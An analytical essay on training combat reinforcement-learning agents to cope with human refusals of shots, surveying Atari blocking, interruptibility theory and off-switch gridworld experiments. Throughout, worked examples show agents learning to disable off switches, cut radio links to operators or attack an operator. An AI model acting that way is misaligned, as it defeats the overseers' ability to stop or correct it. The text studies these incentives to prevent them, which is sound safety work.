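A pilot year isn't a standard unit, so the figure could mean very different amounts of experience. Fifty calendar years of continuous flight is about 438,000 hours, while fifty years of a pilot's time in the air, at an assumed 200 hours a year, is 10,000. Fitting this into five hours of computing would mean simulating about 88,000 hours of flight per hour in the first case and 2,000 in the second. At either speed, frequent refusals would have had to come from a simulated pilot.

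Practice on this scale is consistent with reinforcement learning, although TWZ does not name the training method. It is also unclear whether Centaur learned when to cue a shot. The agent may have learned to choose the cue as an action, or a fixed calculation of whether the missile can reach the target may trigger it. Saab's BVR Gym uses such a calculation to automate the launch, but nothing published links BVR Gym to Centaur.

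If Centaur did learn its cues, the simulator must have had a rule for what happened after each one. The simplest rule is to launch the missile at once, as if the pilot always agreed immediately. A more realistic simulator would add a delay or an occasional refusal. TWZ mentions neither, so it is unknown whether Centaur ever had a cue rejected in training.

Delays seem likely in real use. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, said that the pilot remains the commander and that the agent frees "brain power" for other things. A pilot occupied with those things may take longer to respond to a cue. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each get six kilometres closer during a ten-second delay.

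Some scenarios in the flights left out command-and-control data to test how robust Centaur was to having less information. That is a different problem from dealing with a pilot who has the information and declines to shoot. TWZ reports no case in which the pilot turned down a cue, and he would have had little reason to, since the weapons were simulated and the opponent had agreed to take part.

Centaur only advises on the shot, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If regulators adopted that view, reviewers would have more reason to ask how an agent learned to give its cues, even when a person pulls the trigger.

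### What an untrained policy may do after its first "no"

An agent trained without human refusals has had no opportunity to learn how to get around one or what to do after one. The public accounts of the YFQ-44A and Centaur don't describe an agent being refused, so the effects have to be inferred from how learned policies work.

Take an invented agent that is in a good position to launch a missile. It has learned that firing now is worth 100 points, while turning away is worth nothing. Each second that it stays in position costs 2 points, because the opponent may shoot first. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision per second, the estimated value of waiting a second and then firing is

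−2 + 0.99 × 100 = 97

The agent therefore tries to fire, and if nothing in its input records a refusal, it tries again a second later.

Blocking the firing action would not solve the problem. The agent would then wait, because it estimates that waiting is worth 97 points, against 0 for not waiting. That estimate is wrong because it assumes that the agent can fire a second later, as it always could in training. If the refusal lasts a minute, the agent loses about 91 points for the time it spends in danger, yet its estimate stays at 97 at every step. The agent doesn't try to override the operator, but it keeps flying as though it were about to fire.

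In this example, waiting is the better choice if the chance that the operator relents is more than about 2 per cent each second. The chance may well be that high while the operator is still checking the target's identity, but not once the operator has found out that it is an airliner. The untrained agent can't distinguish these cases and acts in both as if approval were certain.

Repeated cues can also wear the operator down without any learned persistence. Suppose an agent cues the same forbidden shot every five seconds, and the operator approves by mistake 2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken approval within a minute, which contains 12 cues, is

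1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 0.22

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A pilot who has just rejected a target may remember it and be less likely to make a mistake, while a tired or distracted pilot may be more likely to make one. Even so, an error rate that looks tolerable for a single request can create a serious risk when the agent repeats the request many times.

The opponent may also behave in unfamiliar ways. In training, a launch would often have forced the other aircraft to turn away and dodge the missile. After a refusal there is no missile to dodge, so the opponent can keep attacking. The agent then faces an opponent at close range that is not on the defensive, a situation it may rarely have met in training while it still had missiles.

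An agent may also respond to a human refusal as if it were a technical problem. In BVR Sim, for example, a request to fire fails when the aircraft has no radar track. An agent trained under such a rule could learn to seek a better angle on the target after a failed request. If a human then refuses a shot for legal reasons, the agent might fly closer, although no change of position would get the shot approved.

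A late approval creates the opposite problem. The operator may approve a shot that was sensible ten seconds earlier, after the target has turned or a friendly aircraft has crossed the line of fire. The surrounding software could let each request expire after a few seconds, but the agent would still have to fly during that time without any indication of whether an answer was coming.

Adding an indicator for refusals after training would not fix this. If an input to a neural network is zero throughout training, the weights on its connections largely keep their arbitrary starting values. When the indicator first switches on, it may change the policy's behavior unpredictably or have almost no effect. The network needs to be trained with the indicator marking refusals, which requires a simulated operator of some kind.

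A simpler workaround may exist for agents that trained with a limited supply of missiles. These agents have probably learned how to fly after running out, so when the operator refuses a shot, the software could tell the agent that it has no missiles left. The agent would then probably stop cueing shots and head for safety. But it might also abandon a whole mission because the operator refused one target, and the method fails if the agent rarely survived without missiles in training.

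None of these behaviours lets an agent fire by itself if the weapon needs a separate human command, as the Air Force describes for the YFQ-44A. They may still endanger the aircraft and, on the Gripen, its pilot. The pilot could take back control, as the safety pilots on the X-62A can, but would have to notice the problem in time. An uncrewed aircraft depends on a distant operator to do the same over a radio link.

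An agent that handles refusals poorly can also weaken the human's authority over the next shot. A pilot who refuses one shot and then sees the agent stay in a dangerous position has a reason to approve the next doubtful target, even though the agent never learned to pressure the pilot.

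## Experiments in which people blocked an agent's actions

In laboratory experiments, agents have lost reward in training because a person refused an action. None of the public accounts of the X-62A, the YFQ-44A or Centaur describes this happening. The experiments also show how much human time it takes. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues blocked the actions of agents learning to play video games. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues had people take over drones defending a simulated airport, and then trained new agents on the results.

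### Blocked actions in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that protect the agent in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avert each of these at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice that one was about to happen and needed no skill at the games.

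For about the first four hours of training, one of the researchers checked each action before it took effect, with the game running slowly enough for a person to follow. If an action would have caused a catastrophe, the researcher blocked it and the game received a safe one instead. In Pong, the safe action was "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own move without the shot, much like an aircraft that flies on after an operator refuses permission to fire. The agent received a penalty instead of the reward for the safe action.

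The researchers then trained a program called the Blocker to imitate their decisions. It took over the blocking while the agent learned for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The Blocker was not always reliable against the agent it supervised.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

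For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked from causing catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the best total score of an episode, so that causing a catastrophe could never benefit the agent. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them.

In Pong, agents kept trying the forbidden move because they forgot the penalty for it. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen gets no new experience of the penalty there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often a blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game, which was about once in 80 episodes. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to about once in 330. It fell to zero when they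 also made the agent always take its most probable action, but that change did not help while learning was on. An agent that has learned to avoid blocked actions may therefore try them again if it keeps training, so the block has to stay in place.

### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time C with a simple product:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker to recognise them, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

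At 0.8 seconds each, a million decisions take a person 222 hours. In a short 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report a faster rate for Space Invaders, where labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, or 100 hours per million. They estimate that supervising the agent's whole training would have taken 125 hours, so the Blocker saved about 97 per cent of the work.

The formula also shows why collecting examples takes more human time as an agent improves. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent seldom headed for the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that avoided the bottom this reliably, they would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Collection takes even longer in games with rarer dangers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. An agent might need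 100 million frames to reach them all, and watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

Military training runs can be just as long. Palmas's drone-defence agent trained for 80 million steps. At the two Atari rates, a person would need between 8,000 and 18,000 hours to supervise that one run, or four to nine working years of 2,000 hours. A person would probably need longer than the slower rate's 0.8 seconds per step to decide whether a target is legitimate.

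Agents whose actions were blocked improved faster than agents that only received penalties, and they scored better. Training was delayed because the game ran at a human pace, not because the agents needed more steps to learn. A training team can shorten this phase by showing the overseer more of the moments when a block might be needed. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, and calling the overseer only when the agent gets close to danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. In a combat simulator, a team could start episodes just before a doubtful shot.

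### Corrections in a simulated airport defence

In Islam and colleagues' simulator, five friendly drones must catch one intruder before it reaches an airport's restricted zone. Air-defence experts advised on the design, and one of the researchers worked at Thales Digital Solutions, part of a French defence group. Each drone's agent decides only which way to turn. The team gains a point for neutralising the intruder and loses one if it gets through. The agents also get smaller rewards for moving closer to the intruder.

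A person supervises the drones on a map and can set a waypoint for any of them. The drone flies to the waypoint under human control, and its agent resumes control when no waypoints are left. The reward includes no penalty for this temporary takeover.

Islam and colleagues had people correct agents that had already finished training, then used the corrections to train new agents from scratch. Eleven people, most with no experience of drones or defence, each supervised the trained agents for 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers kept 500 episodes that ended in a win. At each update, 30 per cent of the data came from these episodes and 70 per cent from the new agent's own experience. An extra term in the training objective favoured the actions in these 500 episodes.

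In the harder of two scenarios, the new agents won more than 80 per cent of their test episodes after 1,000 episodes of training. Agents without this help needed 3,500 episodes according to one passage of the paper and at least 5,000 according to another. The corrections took about six hours of human time in total. They also helped more than did a set of 500 winning episodes flown entirely by people or a set of 500 flown by a trained agent. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the corrected episodes, which covered thousands more distinct positions than either of the other sets.

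The participants found correcting the drones less demanding and less frustrating than steering all five themselves. But everyone corrected the drones second, and the questionnaire asked them to compare the task with the previous round, so practice may explain part of the difference.

The study offers limited evidence about vetoes because nobody had a reason to call off an attack. Islam and colleagues introduce their topic with an AI system that mistakes a police patrol for an intruder, an error that a human operator might catch, but their simulator contains no such patrol. The only target is an enemy drone, and neutralising it earns the same reward whatever it carries. People therefore took over to help the defending drones win. Even if a person had deliberately let a harmless drone into the zone, the simulator would have scored the episode as a loss, and the new agents would never have learned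 from it because the study stored only wins.

### What a penalty for refused actions teaches

The Atari agents paid for each blocked action, while the airport agents lost nothing when a person took over. To see how much this matters, suppose that an agent must decide whether to request a shot. An approved shot is worth D more than holding fire, the operator approves with probability q, and each refusal carries a penalty c. If a refused agent is otherwise no worse off than one that held fire, requesting the shot is the better choice when

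qD > (1 − q)c

Without a penalty, the agent will request every shot that might help it, however unlikely approval is. If D is 100, a penalty of 100 makes it ask only when approval is more likely than not, and a penalty of 900 only when the chance exceeds 90 per cent. The higher penalty means fewer hopeless requests for the operator, but the agent also gives up shots that the operator would probably have approved.

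Something similar happened in Space Invaders. The agent starts each game on the left, and when the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take 70 hours of labelling to see the agent shoot at those too, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

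The agent had learned where its shots led to penalties, which it could do without knowing about the person who blocked those shots. Its input was the game screen, which did not show the overseer, and it received the same kind of penalty after the Blocker took over. A rule built into the game could have taught it the same behaviour.

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum or stabilise a simulated quadcopter while an automatic check replaced unsafe actions. The agents learned better when they were also penalised for each replacement. The result may not carry over to human operators, because the agents had no way to distract or disable the check.

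If an agent can do that to an operator, penalizing it when the operator refuses gives it more to gain by doing so. In the earlier example of Hamilton's drone, let V be the return from a run without refusals. At a discount factor of 0.95, attacking the operator is worth about 0.36V and accepting the refusals 0.70V. If the refusals also carry penalties totaling 0.4V, accepting them is worth only 0.30V, and attacking becomes the better choice.

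This assumes that the drone can't tell in advance which sites the operator will refuse. If it can, it avoids the penalties by leaving those sites alone, and its return stays at about 0.70V. A penalty is therefore safer when refusals follow a pattern the agent can learn than when they seem random.

If blocking carries no penalty, the agent may instead come to depend on the block. When the game turns every "down" near the bottom of the screen into "up", the agent has little reason to stop choosing "down" there, and its score may not show the dependence. Langlois and Everitt warn against such reliance when a supervisor overrides an agent in training but will be absent when the agent is used.

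### Robots that learn with a person at hand

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory sponsored *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), which cites the Atari experiments. Sponsorship of basic research does not show that any combat agent has trained with people blocking its actions. Most of the recent progress in this kind of training has come from civilian work on robot arms.

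In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained real robot arms to insert computer parts, assemble a shelf and flip objects in a pan. A person watched and could take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. The robot received a reward for completing the task and no penalty for being overruled. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours to learn, and the hardest, fitting a timing belt, took six. The trained robots succeeded in every test, while robots that only imitated people succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on average.

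| Experiment | What the person did | Cost to the agent | Which agent learned from it | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Blocked single actions | A penalty in place of the reward | The blocked agent | About 4 hours per game |
| Airport defence | Took over single drones | None | New agents, from stored episodes | About 6 hours in total |
| Robot arms | Took over the arm | None | The corrected agent | 1 to 6 hours per task |

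Training the robot arms took little human time because they needed little experience. They started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task, and each correction showed them a better action, whereas a veto only rules one out. The person also intervened less as the robot improved. This approach works for tasks that last a few seconds and have an obvious measure of success, but it is less likely to work for a mission in which the agent has to discover its own tactics. The researchers also considered live corrections impractical for one fast task, knocking a block out of a tower with a whip.

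If an agent isn't penalised for a human takeover, the takeover can even count in its favour. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's situation was. The same could happen with flight records from an aircraft like the X-62A. If a safety pilot rescues the aircraft from a dangerous dive and the record counts the rescue as the agent's own success, training on that record could overestimate the value of being in the dive.

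More recent studies examine when people should intervene and how far to trust their interventions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affects learning. It recommends that the operator complete the first three to five episodes, then let the robot explore even after it has gone badly wrong, and demonstrate the task again only after five failures in a row. An operator with a veto over weapons could follow this advice in a simulator, but with live weapons the operator would have to stop a bad action whether or not the agent could learn from it.

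People also make mistakes when they correct robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise simulated robots and found that the supervisors tended to step in when a robot stalled. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Other researchers have adapted their methods to this problem. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, treats takeovers as data of mixed quality, and *OHP-RL* (2026) uses them as signs of what the person prefers rather than as examples to copy.

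Such caution could backfire with military vetoes. In the robot study, "better" means a higher expected return. If the reward doesn't take hospitals into account, an operator who refuses a shot because the target is next to one will look mistaken by this measure. An algorithm that trusts people only when their decisions raise the expected return would then learn least from refusals made for legal or moral reasons.

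Some robotics researchers want to reduce the human time required, even when it is only a few hours per task. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it back to a more promising position. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced human interventions by 57 per cent and raised the success rate by 8.6 per cent. In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, the intervening program learns alongside the robot, and a person can still override both. The experiments in *ReF-HIL* (2026), however, still start each task with 20 human demonstrations and then rely on live human corrections.

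A team that trained a combat agent with human vetoes would face even more pressure to automate them, because its training runs are longer. People might make the first few thousand decisions, and a program would make the millions that follow.

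## Off-switch experiments: when learning algorithms respond to being overridden

An agent may learn nothing from having its actions blocked, even if the training program blocks them millions of times. Some learning algorithms produce the same behaviour whether or not actions are blocked. Others produce agents that give up reward to avoid being overridden. Researchers have analysed this difference mathematically and tested it on small grids where an agent can disable its own off switch. How blocking affects an agent's behaviour depends on the algorithm and on what the training program records after each blocked action.

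### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, ignoring travel time, so the robot does better to stay in and sort. The designers wanted it to favor carrying boxes in, and the human never meant to discourage trips outside.

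Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during training, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. To get there, they use a form of action replacement, in which an interruption temporarily changes the agent's policy. In state s, the agent then takes action a with the probability

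θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy an interruption imposes, such as stopping, and I(s) is the chance that an interruption starts in state s. The factor θ begins below 1 and rises towards 1 during training. Without θ, an interruption that always occurred in some state would keep the agent from ever trying its own action there, so it could not learn what that action was worth. A simulated operator who refused every shot near a hospital would likewise keep a combat agent from learning what those shots were worth. A neural network would probably estimate their value by generalising from other shots, which earned points.

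A small example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how an algorithm can fail this standard. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 at every step in a state where nobody interrupts it, for a return of 1.8. It can earn 1 at every step, for a return of 2, in another state, but there an interruption may force it into an action that earns nothing. If interruptions occur there at least half the time, that return drops to 1.75 or less. An algorithm that includes the interruptions in its estimates therefore learns to stay in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the reinforcement-learning algorithm Q-learning eventually ignores the interruptions, and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa doesn't.

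### A button that disables the off switch

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent walks through a warehouse, one cell per step, to a goal worth 50 points, and loses a point at each step. One cell in a narrow corridor stops the agent half the time. The agent then has to stay there, losing points, until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button disables this mechanism, but the button lies off the shortest path. The button corresponds to the communication tower in Hamilton's story.

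*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, puts the direct route at 8 steps and 42 points and the detour over the button at 12 steps and 38 points. If the corridor stops the agent with probability p, the direct route is worth on average

(1 − p) × 42 − p × 100 = 42 − 142p

At p = 0.5 this is −29, so pressing the button gains the agent 67 points. The detour is worthwhile once p exceeds about 3 per cent. An agent can therefore have a reason to disable even an off switch that people rarely use, if the consequences are bad enough and the button is close.

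Leike and colleagues trained agents on the task with two deep-learning algorithms, for a million steps each. The agents trained with A2C, which learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, pressed the button. Those trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, took the direct route and ignored the risk, but this result depended on a small change to the code. When the corridor stopped an agent that was trying to go left, the simulator replaced "left" with "up", which moved it nowhere. The change made Rainbow learn from "up", the action executed, instead of "left", the action the agent had proposed.

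Rainbow was indifferent to being overridden, but it did respond to penalties. In another of the grids, an agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and its input shows whether the supervisor is there. Agents trained with either algorithm took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. The supervisor in this grid acts only through the reward, which both algorithms are built to increase.

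### Three update rules

Langlois and Everitt extended the theory from interruptions to any change in an agent's actions. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a goes ahead in state s when the agent has policy π. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. Without overrides, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). If an operator refuses half of all shots, the probability that "fire" goes ahead is half the probability that the agent proposes it, and "hold" gets the rest. The model also covers damaged controls and errors from compressing a neural network to fit limited hardware.

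Langlois and Everitt compare three rules for learning the estimate Q(s, a). All three correct the estimate for the executed action a after observing the reward r and the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how far each correction goes. The rules differ only in the target:

| Rule | Target | Action that represents the future |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, b), over all actions b | The action with the highest estimate |
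| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | An action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a″) | The action a″ that actually goes ahead in s′ |

When an operator changes "fire" to "hold", all three rules update the estimate for "hold" and leave the estimate for "fire" unchanged. The rules then estimate the value of the next state, where the operator may refuse again. Q-learning uses the best action there, whether or not the operator would allow it. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy picks before the operator can override it. Neither target depends on P_A, so both rules end with the same estimates they would have reached without an operator.

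Empirical Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action that was carried out, so refusals lower its estimates for states where they are common and for the earlier actions that lead there. The agent learns to steer towards states with fewer refusals. But it doesn't learn to adapt its current action to possible refusals, because it ranks its options as if each would go ahead.

Orseau and Armstrong had already suggested changing the empirical rule into the virtual one to make Sarsa safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues had linked the difference to the division between off-policy algorithms like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms like Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

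The proofs assume that the agent stores its estimates in a table and that every action goes ahead in every state again and again. Overrides can violate the second assumption even if the agent explores at random, because an operator can refuse exploratory actions too. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to settle on. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where an override occurs only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best only while the agent sometimes chooses another.

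### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also tested evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with a higher total return. It uses only the total, not individual steps, so anything that lowers the return, including an override, counts against a policy. The second task in their comparison, also from Leike and colleagues, has a gold coin worth 50 points and, on the way to it, a flask of whisky worth 5. After an agent drinks the whisky, random moves replace 90 per cent of its choices, so it has trouble reaching the gold.

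| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 10^8 training steps, while an appendix reports 10 runs of 10^7 steps. For each algorithm, the final policies from all runs behaved the same way. However, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch towards the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the learning rate, which they fixed at 0.1 on this task because the shrinking rate that their proofs require had spread the penalty for a permanent interruption far too slowly.

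Ignoring the changed actions is a mistake in the whisky task. Q-learning rates the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it counts the flask's 5 points without any drawback. Damage to an aircraft could have a similar effect. If a hard manoeuvre can jam a rudder, and the training program records the jammed rudder's position as the agent's action, Q-learning will not count the jam against the manoeuvre.

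No algorithm got both tasks right, but Langlois and Everitt point out that one could. Q-learning should avoid the whisky if the training program records the moves that the agent proposes after drinking, because the random moves then count as part of the environment. The program would still record the executed action when somebody uses the off switch. In other words, a designer can choose for each kind of interference whether the agent should learn from it. (In a separate experiment, they found that evolution strategies can also learn to behave well only where a supervisor checks.)

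These results come from very small problems. The off-switch grid has seven by eight cells and a button that is either pressed or not, so there are about a hundred states. In 10^8 steps an agent could visit each state a million times on average, whereas an agent in a flight simulator hardly ever meets the same state twice. Rainbow's result suggests that a neural network can ignore overrides too, but Leike and colleagues used a small network on the same grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the task to agents based on language models, but that addresses a different question from how these update rules respond.

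The theory also describes only the eventual result of learning. An algorithm counts as safely interruptible if the influence of interruptions fades with time, so an agent may well avoid interruptions for a while. Teams that train combat agents stop after a limited number of steps and freeze the policy, and the proofs do not establish how much of the influence would remain at that point.

### One refusal, two records

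The effect of the record is easiest to see in a two-step mission. In the first step, a hypothetical agent either flies straight into range of its target or loses 10 points by cutting its radio link on the way. In the second step, it can fire for 100 points or hold for 0. If the link works, the operator changes half of the agent's shots to "hold". If the link is down, the operator's refusals don't reach the agent, so every shot goes ahead. For simplicity, later points are not discounted.

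Suppose first that the training program records the executed action. In the data for the second step, every shot then earns 100 points and every hold earns nothing. Q-learning therefore values "fire" at 100, and the straight approach at 100 too. Cutting the link is worth only 100 − 10 = 90, so the agent does not cut it.

If the program instead records the proposed action, every entry reads "fire", but half of the shots earn 100 points and half earn nothing. With the link working, the average value of "fire" drops to 50. The approach is then worth 50, while cutting the link is still worth 90, so the same algorithm with the same operator learns to cut the link.

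| Record of a refused shot | Learning rule | Value of the straight approach | Value of cutting the link | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold" (executed) | Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | 100 | 90 | Leave the link alone |
| "Hold" (executed) | Empirical Sarsa | 50 | 90 | Cut the link |
| "Fire" (proposed) | All three | 50 | 90 | Cut the link |

Multi-step returns, a common way to speed up learning, can undo the protection. They add up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate. With two-step returns, Q-learning would value the approach by the points that followed it, which average 50, and the agent would cut the link even though "hold" is recorded. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step returns in Rainbow for a related reason. With three-step returns, their agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which means the algorithm no longer ignored the changed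 actions.

The effect of a penalty for refusals also depends on which action the program records. If it records "fire", the penalty makes cutting the link even more attractive, just as it made attacking the operator more attractive in the example of Hamilton's drone. If it records "hold", the penalty applies to holding, so the agent learns that holding fire loses points, which is the opposite of what the penalty is for.

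Ignoring refusals also has a drawback, because an agent that learns from the executed action is likely to propose the same shot again after a refusal, much like an agent trained without an operator. Orseau and Armstrong mention a case where ignoring interruptions would be the wrong goal. An agent that knows when an interruption is coming, say every night at 2 a.m., should prepare for it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. A ceasefire with a known starting time would be a military example.

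An agent might still learn what to do after a refusal without learning to avoid one. The simulator could add a "refused" signal to the agent's input and remove the firing action while the signal is on. Q-learning would then learn the best way to continue, perhaps by turning away. As long as the refused action is recorded as "hold", the estimate for "fire" stays at 100, and the refusals do not lower the value of the approach. This follows from the update rule, but Langlois and Everitt did not test such a signal.

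### Soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation

Combat agents usually learn with more recent algorithms than those Langlois and Everitt tested. Their experiments did not include soft actor-critic, which trained PHANG-MAN, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so how these two algorithms respond to refusals has to be inferred from their update rules.

Soft actor-critic stores past steps in a memory and uses them to train two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy. The critic's target is

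r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − w log π(a′ | s′)]

where w sets the size of the bonus for varied behaviour. The next action a′ comes from the current policy and not from the memory, just as in virtual Sarsa. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. If the memory holds executed actions, soft actor-critic should therefore ignore refusals in the long run, and in the two-step mission it should leave the link alone. If the memory holds proposed actions, it should learn to cut the link. Multi-step returns would weaken the protection here as well. The networks could also blur the difference between states that look alike, which a table cannot do.

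*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues including Everitt (2022), gives two reasons for caution about such conclusions. First, an analyst who treats only the critic as making decisions would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic merely predicts rewards while the actor acts on those predictions. Second, the diagrams from which Langlois and Everitt read off an agent's incentives are reliable only if the rules that govern one part of the world do not depend on the rules that govern another. A simulated operator that a team refits whenever the agent's behaviour changes would break this condition. The second objection doesn't affect the convergence proofs or the grid results, which do not rely on the diagrams.

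PPO works differently. It runs the current policy for a while and then makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected. The difference is the advantage:

A = G − V(s)

G is the return after the action, usually estimated from a mix of observed rewards and predictions, and V(s) is the average return from that state. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update, but this affects only the speed of learning. If an agent in the two-step mission chooses both routes equally often and always tries to fire, the straight approach brings 50 points on average and cutting the link brings 90, so V is 70. The advantage is then −20 for the straight approach and +20 for cutting the link, so PPO would make cutting the link more likely.

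This comparison doesn't use the record of the second step, so writing "hold" instead of "fire" would not stop the refusals from affecting PPO's training. It could even make the agent less likely to hold by itself each time the operator enforced a hold. With the link working, the average return from the firing position is 50 points and a forced hold earns 0, so the hold's advantage is −50.

The closest experimental evidence comes from A2C, which learns from advantages as PPO does and whose agents pressed the button in the off-switch grid. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early and simpler relative of PPO, but the result is harder to interpret. They used a one-step problem in which the actions the agent rated lowest were the most likely to go ahead. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for evolution strategies. It neither ignored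 the changes, as Q-learning did, nor adapted to them successfully, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. The result provides little evidence about radio links, because the problem had no earlier step at which an agent could have avoided the interference.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, argue that switching off learning when a human presses the stop button may not help, because the agent still loses reward if the trial effectively ends there. They propose letting the interrupted agent continue its task and keep collecting reward in a virtual world. For a combat agent that already trains in a simulator, this would mean copying the simulation when the human refuses the shot and training on the copy, in which the shot goes ahead. The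 straight approach would then return 100 points in every run, and cutting the link would bring no extra reward for PPO to reinforce.

Refusals are harder to hide from the learning algorithm when several agents train together. If an operator blocks one aircraft's shots and the whole formation shares the reward, the other agents also lose points. The refusal is part of the environment for those agents, regardless of which action the program records for the blocked aircraft. One of them could learn to cut the link to the operator even if the blocked agent never would.

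## What a simulated operator would need to contain

The operators in the off-switch experiments are little more than a probability that an action will not go ahead. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) simulated a person in much more detail, for a robot clearing a table. They fitted the model to data on when people stop a robot, and the robot that planned with it changed the order of its work so that people stopped it less often. The model has most of the parts that a simulated operator for a combat agent would need.

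### A robot that planned around interventions

The robot had to remove three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reached for an object, a person could let it continue or pick up the object instead. The team's reward depended on the object and on what happened:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
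| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A person who stepped in when the robot came to the glass lost the team 3 points if the robot would have succeeded, and saved it 9 points if the robot would have dropped the glass.

To find out when people step in, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to online participants. At each object, the participants chose whether to intervene, and afterwards they rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. Usable answers from 76 people went into a model with two parts. One part describes how trust changes. It rose when the robot succeeded, and it stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in. The other part turns trust into a decision. A person with more trust expects a higher chance of success, b, and lets the robot continue with the probability

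1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b · (reward for success) + (1 − b) · (reward for failure)

For the glass, x is 12b − 9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance of moving the glass safely therefore lets it try about 35 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent confidence, they let it try about 86 per cent of the time, so a moderate rise in confidence removes most of the interventions.

The robot could not observe trust directly, so it kept an estimate, updated it from what had happened so far, and planned for the highest expected return over the whole task. It started with the bottles, where a failure carried no penalty and people had little reason to step in, and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that modeled trust as constant reached for the glass first.

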